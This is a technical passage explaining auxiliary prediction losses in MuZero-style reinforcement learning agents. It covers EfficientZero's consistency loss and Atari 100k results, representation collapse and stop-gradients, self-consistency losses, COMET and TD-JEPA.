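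Poor exploration is at least as important a cause. But an additional loss could train the encoder on everything else that happens on the screen, so that the agent learns quickly once it finds a reward. The same reasoning applies to agents that find rewards easily but have little data, and most of the evidence comes from such agents.

### EfficientZero's consistency loss

EfficientZero is MuZero Reanalyze with three changes, of which the consistency loss matters most. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye and colleagues argue that MuZero's own targets are not enough when data are scarce. A reward is a single number and often zero, value targets contain the agent's own noisy estimates, and policy targets come from a search that depends on the model. But the next latent state provides at least a few hundred target numbers per step.

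The consistency loss compares the outputs of two branches. The first encodes the current screen and applies the dynamics function with the recorded action. The second encodes the actual next screen. A small network called the projector transforms both results, and another network in the first branch is trained to predict the second branch's output. The error passes back through the dynamics function to the encoding of the current screen, while a stop-gradient blocks it from the second branch. Training repeats the comparison for five unrolled steps.

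The loss depends only on the angle between the two final vectors, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as a perfect match. The search uses the latent states before they pass through the projector. The loss therefore makes unrolled and encoded latent states more similar without requiring them to be equal.

EfficientZero's second change is to predict the sum of the rewards up to each unrolled step instead of each reward separately. In Pong, it's hard to predict exactly when a player who has missed the ball will lose a point, but easy to predict that it will happen soon. If the player loses the point on step 4 and the model predicts it on step 3, only the sum for step 3 is wrong, whereas separate predictions would be wrong for both steps. On a fixed set of Pong games, predicting separate rewards gave a lower error on the training data but a much higher error on new data.

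The third change corrects value targets from old games. EfficientZero uses fewer of a game's recorded rewards the older the game is, then bootstraps from a new search with the current networks.

The standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Scores in the table are percentages of the human score. SPR is a model-free agent with a similar latent-prediction loss.

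| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| SPR | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |
| EfficientZero without summed rewards | 148% | 55% |
| EfficientZero without corrected value targets | 147% | 84% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |

DQN reached a similar level (a mean of 220% and a median of 96%) with 500 times as much data. Breakout inflates EfficientZero's lead in the mean, contributing 55 of its 194 points. Without Breakout, EfficientZero still leads MuZero by about 145% to 52%. Removing the consistency loss also lowers the median more than either of the other removals does.

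The gains were largest in games with frequent rewards, such as Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, EfficientZero scored 97 and MuZero 56, compared with 69,571 for the human. In Freeway, where the player earns a point only by crossing the whole road, both agents scored 21.8. The consistency loss seems to make up for a shortage of data, but it doesn't help an agent find rare rewards.

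It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the encoder. In the test with frozen decoders, the loss made a clear difference only to the unrolled latent states, which suggests that it mainly improves the dynamics function. SPR doesn't plan with its predictions, so its results suggest that the loss can improve the encoder too. However, SPR also differs from the other model-free agents in ways unrelated to this loss.

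### The successors of EfficientZero

EfficientZero V2 extended the method in 2024. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes one of its main additions, a value target that averages the results of simulated trajectories in the search. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k. It also singled out BBF, a model-free agent that periodically resets parts of its network, so agents can also learn from little data without planning with a model.

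Researchers still used EfficientZero V2 as a baseline in 2026, though not always with its standard training. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares AI systems with people learning new games, first trained EfficientZero V2 on simplified levels so that its model could learn easier dynamics.

UniZero, another descendant of MuZero, replaces the dynamics function with a transformer that processes a sequence of latent states and actions. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) applies this design to many tasks at once.

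### Why the latent states don't collapse

With only a consistency loss, the encoder could collapse to a constant. In the corridor, the value loss prevents this because squares 2, 3 and 4 have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and a constant latent state can produce only one of them. But if the agent has never found a coin, all its targets are close to zero and a constant encoder can fit them. Reward and value losses therefore protect least against collapse where rewards are rarest, and there the stop-gradient has to prevent it.

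A small example shows how. Suppose a quantity is 1 now and will be either 0 or 2 at the next step, with equal probability. The encoder multiplies the quantity by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the latent state by p. The best p is 1, since the average of 0 and 2 is 1. The expected squared error is then

$$\tfrac12(w-0)^2+\tfrac12(w-2w)^2=w^2$$

If training can adjust both the prediction and the target, it lowers the error by shrinking w to zero, which is collapse. A stop-gradient treats the targets 0 and 2w as fixed. The prediction w is then too high by w for the first target and too low by w for the second, so the corrections cancel and w doesn't change.

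This depends on the predictor being accurate. With the stop-gradient, the gradient on w is 2pw(p − 1), so w would shrink if p were 1.5 and grow if p were 0.5.

In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved a general version. They assumed a finite list of states, linear prediction, infinitely small training steps and a predictor that is always optimal for the current encoder. Under these assumptions, training never changes the lengths of the encoder's features or the angles between them, so features that start out different can't become copies of each other (a partial collapse). In random test environments, features started to align when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. With ordinary step sizes, features partially collapsed even with the stop-gradient and no added noise, though they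 still captured information about the dynamics.

Ni and colleagues extended the theorem to predictions that depend on actions, to histories of observations, and to targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. They also measured collapse in deep networks by the rank of the latent states, which is roughly the number of independent features in use. On simulated robot tasks with 50-dimensional latent states, both the rank and the returns fell sharply without a stop-gradient.

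Their tests on 20 MiniGrid tasks show the effect of rare rewards more directly. These tasks are small mazes in which the agent sees only its surroundings and earns a reward only when it succeeds. The rank also fell in R2D2, which had no additional loss, so value learning with rare rewards can itself leave an encoder with fewer features. Latent prediction prevented this when the target came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, but not when it came from the current encoder with a stop-gradient, as in EfficientZero.

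### What latent prediction preserves

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the features are useful. In the same idealised setting, Tang and colleagues showed that training never lowers the sum of the squared eigenvalues associated with the encoder's features, provided that each transition is as likely as its reverse and all states are equally common. A feature adds more to this sum if its current value predicts its next value well, so training favours such features.

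Suppose a feature is +1 when the torch in the corridor is lit and −1 when it isn't. If the torch switches with probability 0.9 at each step, the feature's expected next value is −0.8 times its current one, so the eigenvalue is −0.8 and its square is 0.64. If the torch flickers completely at random, the expected next value is 0 and the feature contributes nothing. Latent prediction therefore doesn't encourage the encoder to keep pure noise, but it does favour a regular pattern that has nothing to do with the reward. MuZero's own losses favour neither.

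Even in this setting, training doesn't always reach the best set of features. If transitions are much more likely in one direction than the other, the learned features may be barely better than the random ones training started with. Tang and colleagues addressed this by adding a second encoder that predicts backwards in time, so that each encoder provides targets for the other.

Random events cause another problem. Ni and colleagues show that a squared consistency error trains a deterministic model to predict the average of the next latent states. If a goal in the maze game Collect moves to cell A or cell B with equal probability, the unrolled latent state moves towards the midpoint between the encodings of the two outcomes, much as the observation-prediction network produced a blurry average picture. The harm should be smaller than it was for that network, because MuZero also trains its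 value function on unrolled latent states and can learn the right value for the midpoint. But the consistency loss removes some of the freedom that made the original model suitable for random environments.

### Predicting observations instead

Ni and colleagues also compared three ways of training the encoder: through values alone, with added latent prediction, and with added observation prediction. They kept the method for learning values and policies the same, and none of the agents planned, so the differences must come from representation learning.

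Latent prediction greatly improved learning on most of the standard robot tasks. Ni and colleagues also tested the methods after adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. Observation prediction suffered much more than latent prediction, as expected, because its loss includes the error in predicting the noise. More surprisingly, training through values alone did even worse, although no value depends on the noise. A value loss may not penalise an encoder for ignoring noise, but it can provide too little information for the encoder to learn which inputs are noise.

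In the MiniGrid tasks, the order changed, with observation prediction first, latent prediction second and R2D2 last. The observations were small, clean and deterministic, so predicting them wasted little capacity, and rewards were too rare to train the encoder well. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend observation prediction for rare rewards and latent prediction for noisy observations. They didn't test image observations, where the two recommendations could easily conflict. Montezuma's Revenge, for example, has both rare rewards and a detailed screen.

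For MuZero itself, the evidence on observation losses is mixed. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss hardly changed final performance, but the agent began improving sooner in every task except Humanoid. The clearest benefit was in Acrobot, where rewards are rare. The variant that used search only to compute targets learned nothing there without the reconstruction loss, but began to earn rewards with it, even though the loss ignores rewards.

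### When an extra loss doesn't help

MuZero's board games look very different from these tasks. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark for agents that use Monte Carlo tree search, compared MuZero with and without a consistency loss on three types of input. The loss slowed early learning on board games. Guei and colleagues found that neither a consistency loss nor a heavier reconstruction loss clearly improved playing strength in Go.

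De Vries and colleagues had mixed results with a consistency loss on CartPole and MountainCar. Ye and colleagues point out that those tasks have only a few input numbers, whereas EfficientZero learns from images and has little data. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, because an encoder given a car's position and velocity has little left to learn, while one given thousands of pixels has to learn which of them belong together.

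But an extra loss doesn't always help with image input either. Anand and colleagues found that latent prediction helped MuZero on new Procgen levels and hurt it badly on some new robot tasks. A gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another, so researchers need to measure the effect for each kind of task.

### Making the model and the values agree

Consistency and reconstruction losses both need recorded observations as targets. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar et al.) proposed a loss that compares the agent's predictions with each other, so it also works for action sequences the agent never tried.

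Suppose the agent unrolls its model to square 3 and predicts a value of 7 there. It then imagines another step right and predicts a reward of 0 and a next value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the second prediction implies that square 3 is worth 9, so the two disagree. The most successful version of the loss holds the longer prediction fixed and corrects the shorter one:

$$\left(\operatorname{sg}\left[\hat r_k+\gamma\,\hat v(s_{k+1})\right]-\hat v(s_k)\right)^2$$

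Here sg stands for stop-gradient. The error updates the value function and also backpropagates through the dynamics function that produced the latent state s_k. In practice, the targets can include several imagined rewards.

Agreement alone doesn't make a model's predictions useful, because predictions of zero reward and zero value everywhere also agree perfectly. This failure resembles the collapse of latent prediction, and the precautions are similar. The agent keeps its ordinary losses on real data, and the stop-gradient prevents the error from changing both sides of the comparison at once. When Farquhar and colleagues left out the stop-gradient, performance was poor.

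"Self-Consistent Models and Values" added its self-consistency loss to Muesli and tested it on Sokoban and five Atari games, where it sped up learning in five of the six. Updating only the value function from imagined experience, as in the older Dyna method, consistently made the agent worse. The gain also depended on sampling new actions for the imagined experience, and replaying the recorded actions worked considerably less well. On all 57 Atari games, the median score improved modestly. The loss also helped in 9 × 9 Go, with or without search during the test games.

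Training through a model can improve the encoder's representation even when the agent makes no other use of the model. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that learned its policy without a model, then added a value-predictive model only to supply extra training losses. The agent didn't use the model to choose moves or compute targets. Performance improved, and it improved again with the self-consistency loss. Hessel and colleagues had not made this comparison for Muesli, since they didn't test it without any model.

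The self-consistency loss can spread errors as well as knowledge. In small random environments, Farquhar and colleagues started training with wrong reward predictions. The benefit of self-consistency then shrank faster than Dyna's, because the wrong rewards also distorted the model's transitions.

### An encoder that rewards never change

COMET, introduced in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, takes extra prediction further than EfficientZero. Its encoder first learns to separate objects and background into slots from images collected by a random policy, without rewards, and then stays frozen while the agent learns the task. Its model learns to predict the next slots as well as rewards, values and policies. Because the encoder is frozen, the slot targets can't collapse.

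MuZero's encoder can drop the torch, whereas COMET's would normally give it its own slot. COMET's policy and value networks then assign each slot a relevance score between 0 and 1 and concentrate on the slots with high scores. The paper calls these "causality scores" but cautions that they are learned weights, not measured causal effects.

The paper compares COMET with UniZero, which uses a single latent state, and with other object-based agents on eight visual tasks. COMET had the highest average score early in training. It did especially well in simple scenes with one target and several distracting objects. In a shooting game where most objects mattered, it did about as well as the other agents.

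It had no advantage in Block Lifting, where a robot arm has to pick up a cube. The encoder sometimes put the cube and the background into the same slot. The encoder is frozen, so the agent's rewards can't correct it, even though they depend on the cube. In MuZero, the same mistake would cause errors in the reward and value predictions, and those errors would train the encoder to separate the two.

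### Encoders for tasks that don't exist yet

Training without rewards makes more sense if the agent doesn't know its task in advance. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains encoders from recorded transitions without rewards, so that the agent can pursue a new goal as soon as someone specifies it.

Their method relies on successor features, which are discounted sums of the features that a policy will encounter. Suppose one feature is 1 on square 1 of the corridor, another is 1 on square 5, and both are 0 elsewhere. From square 2, walking right gives successor features of 0 and 0.81, and walking left gives 1 and 0. If the coins on squares 1 and 5 are worth 2 and 10 points, the value of walking right is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the value of walking left is 2. If the coins change to 20 points and 1 point, the values become 0.81 for right and 20 for left. The agent can switch direction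 immediately, without learning new features or predictions.

TD-JEPA has to learn both the features and their sums. A state encoder φ provides the input for predictions, a task encoder ψ provides the features to add up, and a predictor T estimates the sums for a policy labelled z. The loss for one recorded step from s to s′ is

$$\left\lVert T(\phi(s),a,z)-\operatorname{sg}\left[\psi(s')+\gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z)\right]\right\rVert^2$$

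where a′ is the action that policy z would take next. This has the same form as Q-learning's error, with a vector of features in place of the reward. Because the target bootstraps, single recorded steps are enough to learn the long-run effects of policies that nobody has ever run. A second loss with the roles of the two encoders exchanged trains ψ.

At test time, the agent receives some states with their rewards. Linear regression finds the feature weights that best reproduce these rewards, and the weights are the label z of the policy the agent follows.

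Bagatella and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their method can't collapse, under assumptions like those of Tang and colleagues. In practice, they added a loss that keeps the features distinct. They tested the agent on 65 tasks from two benchmarks. The table compares their agent with BYOL, which predicts the latent state one step ahead; BYOL-γ, which predicts further ahead but only for the behaviour policy; and FB, an established method that doesn't use latent prediction. The first two rows give average returns out of 1,000 and the last two give success rates.

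| Benchmark and input | BYOL | BYOL-γ | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, images | 514 | 582 | 456 | 629 |
| DeepMind Control, joint data | 619 | 645 | 648 | 661 |
| OGBench, images | 40.3% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 41.3% |
| OGBench, joint data | 26.4% | 30.4% | 39.0% | 38.0% |

All three latent-prediction methods beat FB on images, where a good encoder should matter most, but FB was competitive or better with joint data. TD-JEPA's advantage over BYOL suggests that predicting the long-run results of many policies produces more useful features than predicting a single step, although the gap is tiny on OGBench images.

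Bagatella and colleagues also reused the trained networks as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning from images. These agents learned much faster than agents that started from scratch, and a frozen encoder was often good enough. These results are more encouraging than MuZero's weak transfer to new robot tasks, but the two experiments used different tasks and training data, and Bagatella and colleagues didn't test an encoder trained on rewards and values. The method also starts from a fixed set of recordings, so if nobody in them reached the treasure in a game like Pitfall, training without rewards would not reveal where it is.
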